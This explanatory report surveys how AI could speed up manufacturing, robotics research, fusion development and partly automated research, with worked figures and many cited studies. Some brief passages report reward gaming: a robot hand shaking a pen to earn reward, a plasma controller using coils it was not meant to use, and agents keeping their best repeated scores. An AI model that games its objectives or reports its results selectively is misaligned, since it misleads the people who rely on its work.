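AI can make manufacturing cheaper without new materials by finding better settings for machines a company already owns. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and AI finds settings that give 10 percent more usable products from the same materials, labour and equipment. The cost of each one falls to about $91. The plant, permits and customers are already in place, so the savings could begin within weeks.

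A cheaper material might save more. If materials account for $50 of the $100 and a substitute costs half as much, the product costs $75. But the company may have to qualify the product again and may need different equipment. The protein experiment was an early example of this kind of saving, though it cut only the cost of the reaction mixture, not the full cost of running a plant.

Building a new factory takes even longer. A company needs a site, permits, a power supply, specialised machines and people to install them. It then has to adjust the finished plant until its output passes the customers' tests. AI could draw up the design in days, but the design depends on results from the pilot plant, and the machines may come from suppliers that already have long queues.

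The company could order equipment and start building before the pilot plant has finished its tests. That might save a year or more if the process works as expected, and better predictions from AI would reduce the risk. But if the tests reveal a serious problem, the company will have to rebuild part of the factory before it has made anything to sell.

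## Could AI research better robots, and would robots speed up research?

Many manual jobs in laboratories and factories, from refilling containers to installing machines, still need people. If AI could develop better robots, those robots could run more experiments and build more equipment, including more robots. AI agents already do a good deal of robotics research in simulation, but it's harder to get the results to work on a real machine.

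### How a language model does robotics research

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning. The robot tries many actions in a simulator, code called a *reward function* scores them, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Reward functions are hard to get right. If engineers want a robot hand to spin a pen but the code rewards it for keeping the pen moving, the hand may learn to shake the pen instead.

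*Eureka* (2023), from NVIDIA and its university partners, used GPT-4 to write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training. The simulator trained a policy with each function, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the code. Its reward functions worked at least as well as human-written ones on every task in one set and on 15 of 20 tasks in another that tested dexterity. Most of them also scored behaviour quite differently from the human versions.

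Eureka automated one part of a robotics researcher's job. According to *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), a person usually still has to interpret failures, decide what to change next, manage long training runs and remember what didn't work. Newer agents do much of this work. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent did most of the work in fourteen waves of experiments on a four-legged robot, while a person set the broad direction.

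### Does it help to give AI a researcher's taste?

Tests of research taste usually measure whether a model agrees with experts. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at Caltech (2026) instead gave an AI system a record of one researcher's taste and looked at how the system's research changed. The system developed policies that steer a simulated robot dog across a 30-metre room full of obstacles. The policies were trained in rooms with about 36 obstacles and tested in rooms with between 9 and 144. The score was an average success rate out of 100 that gave crowded rooms more weight.

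The system pursued eleven lines of research in parallel. Before each experiment, it wrote down a prediction and the result that would prove it wrong, and couldn't change either afterwards. In one version, the agents consulted the taste record, called kkanbu, when they chose literature searches, experiments and follow-up analyses, while in the other they made these choices themselves.

| | With the taste record | Without it |
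|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Predictions that failed, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best trained policy | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adjusted a policy's behaviour after training | 5 | 0 |
| Best score with such an adjustment | 92.4 | Not tried |

The adjustment that scored 92.4 was a filter that changes the robot's speed when it is heading for an obstacle. The filter raised an existing policy's score by about five points, but the team used the same test to choose the best of five settings, so the true gain may be smaller.

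The record seems to have changed what the system investigated more than how well it performed. It also helped the system carry lessons from one line of research to another. Without it, seven lines separately discovered the same problem before one of them fixed it. The problem was that the policies were learning from an expert program that never stepped sideways in any of its 8.65 million recorded moments. When the system added sidestepping to the demonstrations and retrained, it produced the best trained policy of the study.

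These differences are weak evidence about taste because a different researcher ran each version. Both versions also reflected much of the researcher's taste through the scoring and the required predictions.

The study is more encouraging about how AI judges its results. In one line of research, the agents recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failure because they had predicted at least three. The agents in Epoch's InnovationEval, by contrast, repeated training runs and kept the best scores. Making agents commit to a prediction in advance is an easy safeguard, although the Caltech team didn't run a version without it for comparison.

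### From simulation to a real robot

Zhang and colleagues did all their experiments in simulation and don't claim that the policies would work on a real robot dog. *SimEX* (2026) explains that such policies often fail on real robots because a simulator can't exactly reproduce what a robot's sensors detect, the shapes of objects or what happens when things touch. For example, a policy that depends on a block sliding a certain distance may fail if the real table is slightly stickier.

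*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap by testing three coding agents on pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on a real robot. The agents used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, which now have successors.

The team then let agents combine several training methods and work directly on real robots. People first helped the agents build a system that automatically reset the equipment and checked each result. The agents then ran the experiments without help, and their policies reached 99 percent success at tasks such as putting pins into holes and cutting a zip tie. But the robot could retry up to eight times in each trial. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on 45 percent of them would score 99 percent.

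Adding robots sped up the research, but not in proportion. One robot took about five hours to master the block-pushing task and eight took about two, so the work went two and a half times as fast but used about three times as much robot time. With more robots, the agents spent more time reading each other's results while the robots stood idle.

Because real tests are expensive, researchers still do relatively few of them. *SEAR* (2026) tested seven leading models on 330 simulated tasks but only five physical ones. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), agents running on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra designed whole robots, but the researchers built every physical one and judged its performance from videos.

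### The shortage of physical data

Robots also have much less data to learn from than chatbots do, because ordinary text doesn't record physical details such as how hard to grip a wet tube. The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025) notes that chatbots can draw on the entire web, while robots need data from the real world.

The right training data can greatly improve a robot's performance. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports results from the robot maker Figure, whose humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour.

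Xiaomi trained its factory robots' model on 100,000 hours of real robot data, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). One robot working without a break would take more than 11 years to collect that much, while a hundred would take about six weeks. Putting more robots to work could therefore help train better ones, provided their work is varied, because another thousand hours of loading the same part would probably teach a robot little about opening a bottle.

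### Robots at the laboratory bench

Most laboratory robots are fixed machines that do a few operations very well. Ginkgo's automation carts are unusually easy to reprogramme. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes them as modular blocks on wheels. But people still have to load such machines and fix faults, and King notes that automating even these simple-looking jobs takes good vision and dexterity.

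A more flexible robot could also use instruments designed for people. Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab* reports that only about 5 percent of the instruments on a scientist's bench work with standard automation. The start-up Medra has installed about a hundred general-purpose robotic arms with cameras and other sensors in San Francisco, and hopes to automate 75 percent of biotech tasks. People still unpack and load the supplies, and the system can't distinguish between colourless liquids.

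The best figures for varied bench work come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent*. Their two-armed robot learned to handle pipettes, tubes, culture plates and an incubator. They tested it on a 20-step procedure for adding liquid to a plate and putting the plate in the incubator, and on a 31-step procedure for washing a plate.

| | 20 steps | 31 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success if every step works 96.9% of the time | 53% | 38% |
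| Actual success without correcting mistakes | 54% | 40% |
| Actual success when the robot could correct mistakes | 66% | 58% |

The robot's individual skills worked 96.9 percent of the time on average. Five skills, including replacing a lid and tightening a cap, caused 33 of the 39 failures in single-skill tests, so improving those five could help a lot. If every step worked 99.5 percent of the time, the robot would complete the longer procedure about 86 percent of the time, even without correcting mistakes.

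People spent six hours teaching and correcting the robot for the first procedure, but just under two hours for the second, because 17 of its skills carried over unchanged. The two procedures share most of their steps, though, so a very different experiment would need more teaching. The tests also measured only whether the robot handled everything correctly, not whether it could produce useful biological data.

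Fixed machines also make mistakes. A liquid-handling robot can fail to dispense a sample and record no error, and *AEGIS* (2026) warns that the resulting false data can mislead the AI that plans the next experiments. But when a laboratory repeats a procedure thousands of times, engineers can build a machine that doesn't need many of the movements a general-purpose robot gets wrong.

### Robots in factories

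Factories show the same trade-off. In 2025, a Figure robot spent months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts for conventional robotic arms to weld. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. At three parts per car, that is about one set every two and a half minutes, compared with a target of 84 seconds, though some of that time may have been spent waiting for the production line. Figure also aimed to place more than 99 percent of sets correctly without human intervention, but it published these targets without the results.

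Other companies have published success rates. Xiaomi's robot improved its success rate at loading nuts from 90.2 to 98 percent, one point below human workers, in four months, according to *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, 2026). Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives figures from Aitu, which makes robots for garment factories. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) relied on interviews with roboticists for its information on warehouse robots that unload boxes.

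| Task | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading boxes in a warehouse | Over 99% | Rivière and Denain |
| Loading nuts in a car factory | 98% | 辛 |
| Separating pieces of one type of fabric | 97% | Xinhua |
| Sorting car console panels | 90% | 辛 |
| Washing a culture plate in 31 steps | 58% | BioAgent |
| Household tasks in unfamiliar homes | 56% | Salvador |

Most of these figures come from companies that sell or use the robots, and the tests differ. Even so, robots clearly succeed most often at short, repeated tasks in places set up for them. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoid robots can do individual processes well but can't yet run an entire production flow without people.

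Rivière and Denain conclude that purpose-built automation will outperform a general robot trained for only one task. A general robot is useful when the work varies. In its newer job at BMW, a Figure robot sorts parts that may have shifted or turned in their containers, so a fixed series of movements wouldn't work (Figure, *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, 2026).

General robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Working 20 hours a day, a robot that is three times slower does nearly seven hours of human work, and one that is ten times slower does two. Such robots could still help a laboratory that is short of technicians, and AI could use them to start experiments at any hour. They wouldn't make cells grow faster, and a slow robot could lengthen an experiment that depends on precise timing.

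### The industrial explosion

Some forecasts go much further and assume that robots will eventually do all the physical work in industry. Robots could then build and staff new factories, mines and power stations, including factories that make more robots, and the output would pay for further expansion. Today, the supply of workers limits how many factories a country can run. If factories could make robots to do that work, production could keep doubling, which some people call an *industrial explosion*.

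*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, based the estimate on US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, so this growth wouldn't require AI to make any scientific discoveries.

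Suppose such an economy starts with one million robots, and their number grows in step with its output.

| Doubling time | What Binder associates with it | Robots after 5 years | Robots after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Reinvesting nearly everything | 32 million | 1 billion |
| 20 months | Reinvesting half of output | 8 million | 64 million |
| 2 years | Using no fossil fuels | 5.7 million | 32 million |
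| 4 years | The first doubling of electricity supply | 2.4 million | 5.7 million |

If the number of robots doubles every two years instead of every year, the economy will have 1/32 as many after ten years, so the forecast is very sensitive to delays that sound minor.

Binder expects a slow start, with total production taking several years to double, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. He also estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing round-the-clock labour at $30 an hour, if it works as fast as a person. At a third of human speed, it would take about four months, and at a tenth, nearly 14 months, not counting repairs or electricity. Aitu estimates that its own robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, which could still make it a good investment.

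Supply chains are a more serious problem. A robot factory can't double its output if the supplier of one essential part can't. Binder's tables do count suppliers and their suppliers. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works if most people can learn the remaining task. It helps less if specialised machines are scarce or a new material needs years of testing. The tables record what industries buy, but not how long a new factory takes to make parts its customers will accept.

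Binder argues that there are enough minerals for a far larger economy, and that mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output. If mining became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by only about 9 percent. But a cheap input can still cause a long delay. If a new copper mine took ten years to open, robots that needed its copper could not be built until then.

Energy would also slow growth in the early years. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and then another two years to double again. The first doubling would be slow because the industry is already large and new plants require a lot of equipment. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do great damage to the climate. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace them, but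 with the slower two-year doubling time in the table.

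## Could AI bring fusion power sooner?

Fusion could generate electricity for a fast-growing economy without burning fossil fuels, but nobody has built a fusion power station. AI already helps physicists control experiments and plan new ones, and in 2026 LLM agents began searching for better machine designs in simulation. Much of the remaining work is construction and testing.

### How a tokamak works

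Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Most planned power stations would use two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which fuse to make helium and a fast neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. That takes temperatures above 100 million °C, at which the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons.

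A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets that hold the plasma away from the walls. Holding it there is difficult because the plasma keeps moving. If operators stretch the plasma vertically, it holds heat better but tends to drift up or down, so the magnets have to keep correcting its position. In a *tearing instability*, the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break, and heat leaks out. This often ends in a *disruption*, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine.

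### Net energy is not net electricity

Physicists measure success by the gain, *Q*, the fusion power divided by the heating power put into the plasma. At Q = 1, the plasma releases as much energy as it receives. A power station needs a much higher Q because it loses energy in its heaters and when it turns heat into electricity.

The table gives a simplified example in which 25 megawatts (MW) of heating reaches the plasma, the heaters waste half the electricity they use, and the plant turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity.

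| Q | Fusion power | Electricity generated | Electricity left after running the heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 MW | 20 MW | −30 MW |
| 4 | 100 MW | 50 MW | 0 |
| 10 | 250 MW | 110 MW | 60 MW |
| 20 | 500 MW | 210 MW | 160 MW |

The plant also has to power its pumps and cool its magnets before it can sell anything.

Only one machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, has achieved a Q above 1, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*. It fires lasers at a small capsule of fuel, and its Q counts only the laser energy that reaches the target as input, not the much larger amount of electricity needed to fire the lasers. No tokamak has reached Q = 1.

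### AI at the controls

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control the magnets of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Engineers normally build several controllers for a plasma's position, current and shape, and have to redo much of the work for each new shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with a single neural network (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). It read the machine's sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

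People chose the plasma's shape, and the network learned in a simulator how to produce it. The network then controlled the real machine without further training. In the main test, the edge of the plasma was typically less than a centimetre from its target. The network also held two separate plasmas in the chamber for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but with far more engineering work.

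One early controller kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such surprises, reports that the team took those coils away from the controller and retrained it so that it wouldn't strain the machine.

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, that aimed to prevent tearing instabilities. The team trained a controller to adjust the total power of the beams that heat the plasma and one feature of the plasma's shape. A conventional system calculated the magnet currents and the power of each beam. During training, a model based on earlier experiments predicted the risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller received a reward for high pressure if the risk stayed below a limit, and a penalty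 if it didn't.

The team tried three limits, with one plasma for each.

| Risk limit | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (most cautious) | A large instability appeared after 5.5 seconds |
| 0.5 | The plasma lasted until the planned end |
| 0.7 | The plasma lasted until the planned end, but at higher risk |

The cautious controller failed because it had already cut the beam power to the lowest level people allowed, so it couldn't cut any further when the model predicted trouble. Its training hadn't included that minimum. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and three plasmas are too few to show how reliable the method is.

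The DIII-D result matters more for future power stations. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) write that conventional control has largely solved fast magnetic stabilisation, while tearing is still an open problem. They also show that an LLM is too slow to take over the controls, because the tearing controller has about 0.6 milliseconds to calculate each response. Fusion laboratories therefore use tiny, specialised networks. The smallest one tested in the paper has about 3,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and calculates a response in under four millionths of a second. An LLM could still plan experiments between plasmas, when minutes or hours are available.

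### TORAX and the DeepMind partnership

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an MIT spinout that is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The two companies had already been working together informally. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three areas of work.

The first is simulation. DeepMind's open-source program TORAX calculates how heat, electric current and matter move through the core of a plasma. It is fast and *differentiable*, meaning it can calculate how a small change to each setting would affect the result. An optimiser can then adjust the settings in a useful direction instead of guessing. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* says that such simulations used to need a patchwork of programs in different languages.

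The partners also use TORAX to search for operating scenarios. A scenario is a plan for the magnet currents, fuel and heating during one *pulse*, a single run of the machine. AI can try millions of plans in simulation and pick those that should produce the most power within the machine's limits.

The last area is real-time control, as at TCV, but a controller for SPARC would have more to manage. CFS compares real-time control to flying a plane, and searching for scenarios to planning the flight. SPARC's exhaust heat will fall on a small part of the wall, and a controller could sweep it back and forth so that no spot gets too hot.

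People choose the goals and limits for all of this work, so these tools do much less than a principal investigator would. Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership* notes that DeepMind's role is to improve modelling and operation, not to change SPARC's core design.

The simulations also need to be corrected against real data, which is scarce. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) trained a model of plasma behaviour on more than 8,000 tokamak pulses from over a decade of experiments. The pulses lasted roughly five seconds each, or only about 12 hours in total. Sensors record a great deal in five seconds, but none of the pulses had a Q above 1.

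This gap matters because a plasma with a high Q largely heats itself. The helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy and leave most of it in the plasma. At Q = 10, they provide about twice as much heat as the external heaters. Researchers can use a simulator to predict how such a plasma will behave, but they need a machine like SPARC to test the prediction.

### Have language models directed fusion research?

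LLM agents have directed some fusion design work, but only on computers. The best example is work on the *stellarator*, a relative of the tokamak with twisted magnetic fields. A stellarator doesn't need a large current in its plasma, which makes it less prone to disruptions. But its shape is very hard to design, because designers have to choose thousands of numbers and turbulence can carry heat out of the plasma.

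*AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* (Churchill, Landreman and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that was trained on more than 200,000 simulations and predicts turbulence in milliseconds. Using the network instead of the full simulator cut the time for one optimisation from 12 hours to under ten minutes.

In early results, the new shapes cut the predicted heat loss by 25 to 50 percent, but further simulation showed that the plasma would hardly get any hotter. The researchers realised they had been reducing turbulence under conditions the plasma would never reach. The temperature in a stellarator rises towards the centre, and once that rise is steep enough to set off strong turbulence, it doesn't get much steeper. The researchers therefore looked instead for shapes that allow a steeper rise.

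They then gave the problem to OpenAI's Codex agent. It wrote a plan and a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps the best designs and mixes and alters them to make new ones. The agent completed 758 optimisations in about 72 hours of computing. People only had to extend the running time and make some minor edits to keep certain inputs fixed.

The highest-scoring design was wrong. Its magnetic field was unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network had no basis for its prediction of almost no turbulence in two places. The design also failed a basic check on its magnetic surfaces. The agent's score didn't include that check, so the algorithm kept using invalid designs to generate new ones.

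The valid designs improved the simulated temperature at the centre by a median of about 20 percent and by about 44 percent at best, compared with about 10 percent in earlier work. These gains are useful, but the simulations simplify how electrons behave, so Churchill and colleagues don't treat the results as forecasts for a real reactor. People also made the most important decision, which was to change the goal.

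Codex left the choice of each new design to its algorithm. When the researchers asked the LLM to choose the next steps itself, it got stuck making small changes. Zhang, Meng and Xu had more success with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization* (2026). Over eight rounds, the model studied the latest results for each of 23 starting shapes and chose which optimisations to run next. The number of shapes that met all the requirements rose from five to 19.

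In a separate run of 50 rounds, the model sometimes accepted a worse result on one measure to fix another, then recovered the loss later. The study didn't compare the model with a simple rule or random choices, so it doesn't show whether this was good judgement. It also didn't check whether anyone could build coils to produce these shapes. *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization* (Kaptanoglu and Gil, 2026) addresses that later stage. In its system, an LLM or a genetic algorithm picks the next coil designs to try, and the calculations include the mechanical stress on the coils.

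There is similar work on laser fusion. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) presents MADA, in which LLM agents run simulations of fuel capsules and use the results to improve the design. Jon Belof of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told R&D World that his team was putting AI "in the driver's seat of a supercomputer".

Los Alamos National Laboratory plans a harder test, in which it will ask its fusion LLM, Prospero, to design a new laser-fusion experiment. Scientists will carry it out and then ask the model to improve on the result. Prospero would then be part of a research loop that includes a real experiment, unlike the AI in the design projects above.

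### SPARC and ARC

SPARC is the machine most likely to show soon whether a tokamak can pass Q = 1. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives its predicted output as 50 to 100 MW of fusion power, with a Q above 10. SPARC won't generate electricity, but CFS plans to build a power station in Virginia, called ARC, that will.

| Milestone | What CFS has forecast or reported |
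|---|---|
| SPARC's construction | Almost 80 percent complete around September 2026 |
| First plasma in SPARC | 2027 |
| Q above 1 in SPARC | After first plasma, as soon as possible |
| ARC supplies the grid with about 400 MW | Early 2030s |

The construction figure comes from Harvard Press' *Tour SPARC fusion machine under construction at CFS*, a notice inviting people to visit the site. It isn't a good guide to the time remaining, because Commonwealth Fusion Systems put the figure at nearly 75 percent when only two of the 18 large D-shaped magnets were in place (*CFS begins preparing a home for our 100 million degree fusion plasma*).

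OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion installs first of 18 magnets in SPARC reactor* reports the 2027 target for first plasma. This is slightly later than the schedule in Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), which had SPARC fully switched on in late 2026 or early 2027. Commonwealth Fusion's co-founder Brandon Sorbom gave no date for Q above 1 in an April 2026 remark on the website Mentat, saying only that it would follow "as fast as humanly possible".

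First plasma will be a gentle test of the machine. CFS will then raise the power over many pulses, and TORAX could help most at this stage. Operators could reach Q above 1 in several ways, such as using the strongest magnetic field with a relatively calm plasma, or a weaker field with a plasma that holds its heat better. Good simulations could help them choose which to try first and avoid some failed pulses.

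CFS is already preparing for ARC. August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that the company has applied to connect the plant to the grid. In September, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced a large order of superconducting tape for its magnets. Ordering parts before SPARC has run saves time, but it's also a bet that SPARC's results won't force major changes to ARC.

### What can better thinking shorten?

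The table sorts the remaining work by how much AI could plausibly help.

| Task | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the machine | Searching for shapes and coils | Checking the best ones with slower, more complete simulations |
| Planning pulses | Trying millions of plans in simulation | Running real pulses to correct the simulator |
| Controlling the plasma | Training controllers | Testing them on the machine |
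| Making magnets | Improving designs and spotting faults | Producing tape, then winding and testing each magnet |
| Construction | Scheduling work and finding clashes in the plans | Making large parts and assembling them in order |
| Neutron damage | Choosing promising materials | Exposing samples to fast neutrons for years |
| Breeding tritium | Designing the equipment | Building it and proving that it makes enough |
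| Licensing | Preparing safety analyses | Official review and public consultation |

AI helps most with the first three, which are largely computer work, and less with magnets and construction. CFS tested its first large magnet in 2021 and a model of another type in 2024, and by August 2026 it had tested 13 of SPARC's D-shaped magnets. More workers and machines can make magnets in parallel, but most assembly steps have to be done in order. Modern Power Systems' *Assembly of SPARC tokamak underway* explains that the vacuum vessel has to go inside the D-shaped magnets before CFS can add the ring-shaped magnets around them, lower the central magnets into place and seal the machine.

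Neutron damage may take longer still to understand. The neutrons carry four-fifths of the fusion energy, and magnets can't steer them because they have no electric charge. They hit the walls, knock atoms out of place and create helium inside the metal, which can make it brittle. Researchers can test some of this in ordinary nuclear reactors, but most of the neutrons there are slower and produce much less helium in steel.

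Other wall tests are much faster. At DIII-D, researchers can swap small samples of material every 15 minutes to see how they withstand contact with the plasma. But testing whether a wall can survive five years of neutrons in a power station would take five years with a neutron source of the same intensity. A stronger source would be quicker, provided it damages the material in the same way. SPARC's pulses are too short to show whether a wall would last five years.

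Tritium is hard to supply because it's radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and hardly any exists in nature. A plant of ARC's size, producing roughly 1,000 MW of fusion power, would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running. The world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. Fusion plants will therefore have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with a *blanket* containing lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs neutrons.

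Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons when struck. A small difference in how much tritium a plant makes would have a large effect on how fast fusion could spread. Suppose a new plant needs 5 kilograms of tritium to start. An existing plant that makes 5 percent more than it burns could supply this in just under two years. With a surplus of 1 percent, it would take about 12 years, partly because some of the stored tritium would decay in the meantime.

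AI could design better fusion reactor blankets, but engineers still have to test them. In January 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced a partnership with Kyoto Fusioneering, a Japanese company with a blanket test facility in Kyoto, to develop a fusion test facility in Tennessee (American Nuclear Society, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*).

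Licensing depends more on political choices than on intelligence. In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like conventional nuclear reactors. That decision could easily save more time than having AI write license applications.

### Altman's prediction

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI and a major investor in the fusion company Helion, has predicted that AI will "unlock" fusion, which suggests that a missing idea is holding it back. CFS doesn't believe this is true of SPARC. Phil Snyder, who leads the company's plasma physics, says it designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so passing 1, the threshold for net fusion energy, is "not an extremely difficult milestone". If Snyder is right, CFS mainly needs to finish building the machine, and a more capable AI wouldn't speed that up much.

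So far, AI has had no visible effect on CFS's schedule. When the company announced the DeepMind partnership in 2025, it expected ARC to supply power in the early 2030s, and it gave the same forecast in August 2026. Even if ARC meets that date, its success will be weak evidence for Altman's prediction, because the strong magnets that make such a compact machine possible passed their first large test in 2021, before LLM agents existed.

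The prediction is more plausible for the plants that come after ARC. Suppose a company spends six years building a power station and then finds that its blanket makes too little tritium. Replacing the blanket could take years, and rebuilding the plant would take longer. An AI that predicted the problem before construction would save far more time than one that only finished the drawings early. AI might also find a stellarator design with simpler coils or a wall that engineers can replace quickly, which would make mistakes easier to correct.

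To make such predictions reliably, AI will need measurements from high-gain plasmas, working blankets and materials exposed to fast neutrons for years. SPARC could provide the plasma measurements within a few years. The others will take longer, so AI's largest contribution to fusion will probably come after the first power stations are running.

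## How much faster does research go when only part is automated?

Drug development, new materials and fusion all combine work that AI can speed up enormously with work that it can hardly speed up. A few simple formulas show how much faster the whole project goes, and economists use similar ones to estimate how fast technology and the economy could grow. People who agree on the mathematics still reach very different answers because they disagree about whether money and people can move to the slow steps, and whether AI can replace those steps with faster ones.

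### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a program runs on many processors when only part of the work can use them. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) gives his law in a form that works equally well for research. If a share *f* of a project's time goes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

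If a 100-week project includes 40 weeks of thinking, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts that part to less than three days, but the other 60 weeks remain. Here *f* is 0.4 and *s* is 100, so the speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.66. Infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to about 1.67.

If only a fraction *f* of research time can be compressed, no AI can speed research up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). A tenfold speed-up therefore requires compressing at least 90 percent of the time, and a hundredfold one requires at least 99 percent. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who supervise AI agents. The fixed part is then the share of decisions so new that a person has to make them, and adding agents doesn't reduce it.

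*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) works through a three-year biomedical project. The project has 24 months of mental work, including writing and publication, and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which are spent waiting for biological processes that nobody can speed up. The table shows how many months the project takes at different speeds.

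| | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 2 times as fast | Laboratory work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work at today's speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Mental work 2 times as fast | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Mental work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Speeding up only the mental work makes the project about three times as fast. Speeding up both kinds of work makes it ten times as fast, and the three months of waiting for the biology then take up 83 percent of the total time. If the biology took six months instead, the best speed-up would fall to about 5.6 times.

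The factor of 100 is also optimistic, because it comes from narrow tasks. One AI system, for example, wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, a job that takes a person 10 to 40 hours. When Hebenstreit and colleagues showed their highest estimates to eight senior biomedical researchers, seven thought the figure for running experiments was too high. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought that figure was too high as well. The researchers' own projects had taken six years on average, and one pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time".

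Some of the time attributed to mental work is also spent waiting. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. AI could write the reviews in minutes, but the wait would shrink only if journals changed how they work.

### One project or many?

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. In 1988, John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors often tackle bigger problems instead. A research organisation can likewise use AI to run more projects in the same time.

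A laboratory might improve an enzyme in eight rounds, each with a week of planning and a three-week experiment. Each round depends on the last, so the work takes 32 weeks. With instant planning it takes 24. If AI also lets fifty laboratories each improve a different enzyme, they will finish fifty enzymes in 24 weeks, about 67 times the original output per week, but each enzyme will still take 24 weeks.

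Published speed-ups often mix these two gains together. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person would have done. The system handled 16 samples at once. If it ran full batches day and night, each batch took about four and a half hours, roughly the half-day a person needed for one experiment. So although the system produced far more data, each result may have taken as long as it would have by hand.

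Parallel work brings the first success sooner when most attempts fail. If each approach to treating a disease has a 10 percent chance of working, and the approaches fail for unrelated reasons, trying 22 at once gives a 90 percent chance that at least one works. Trying approaches one after another would take ten attempts on average to find one that works. Parallel work helps much less if all 22 approaches rest on the same mistaken idea about the disease.

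### Can thinking replace experiments?

Scientists can sometimes think harder and do fewer experiments, or do more experiments and think less. Economists describe such trade-offs with a *production function*, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A simple one for research is the harmonic mean:

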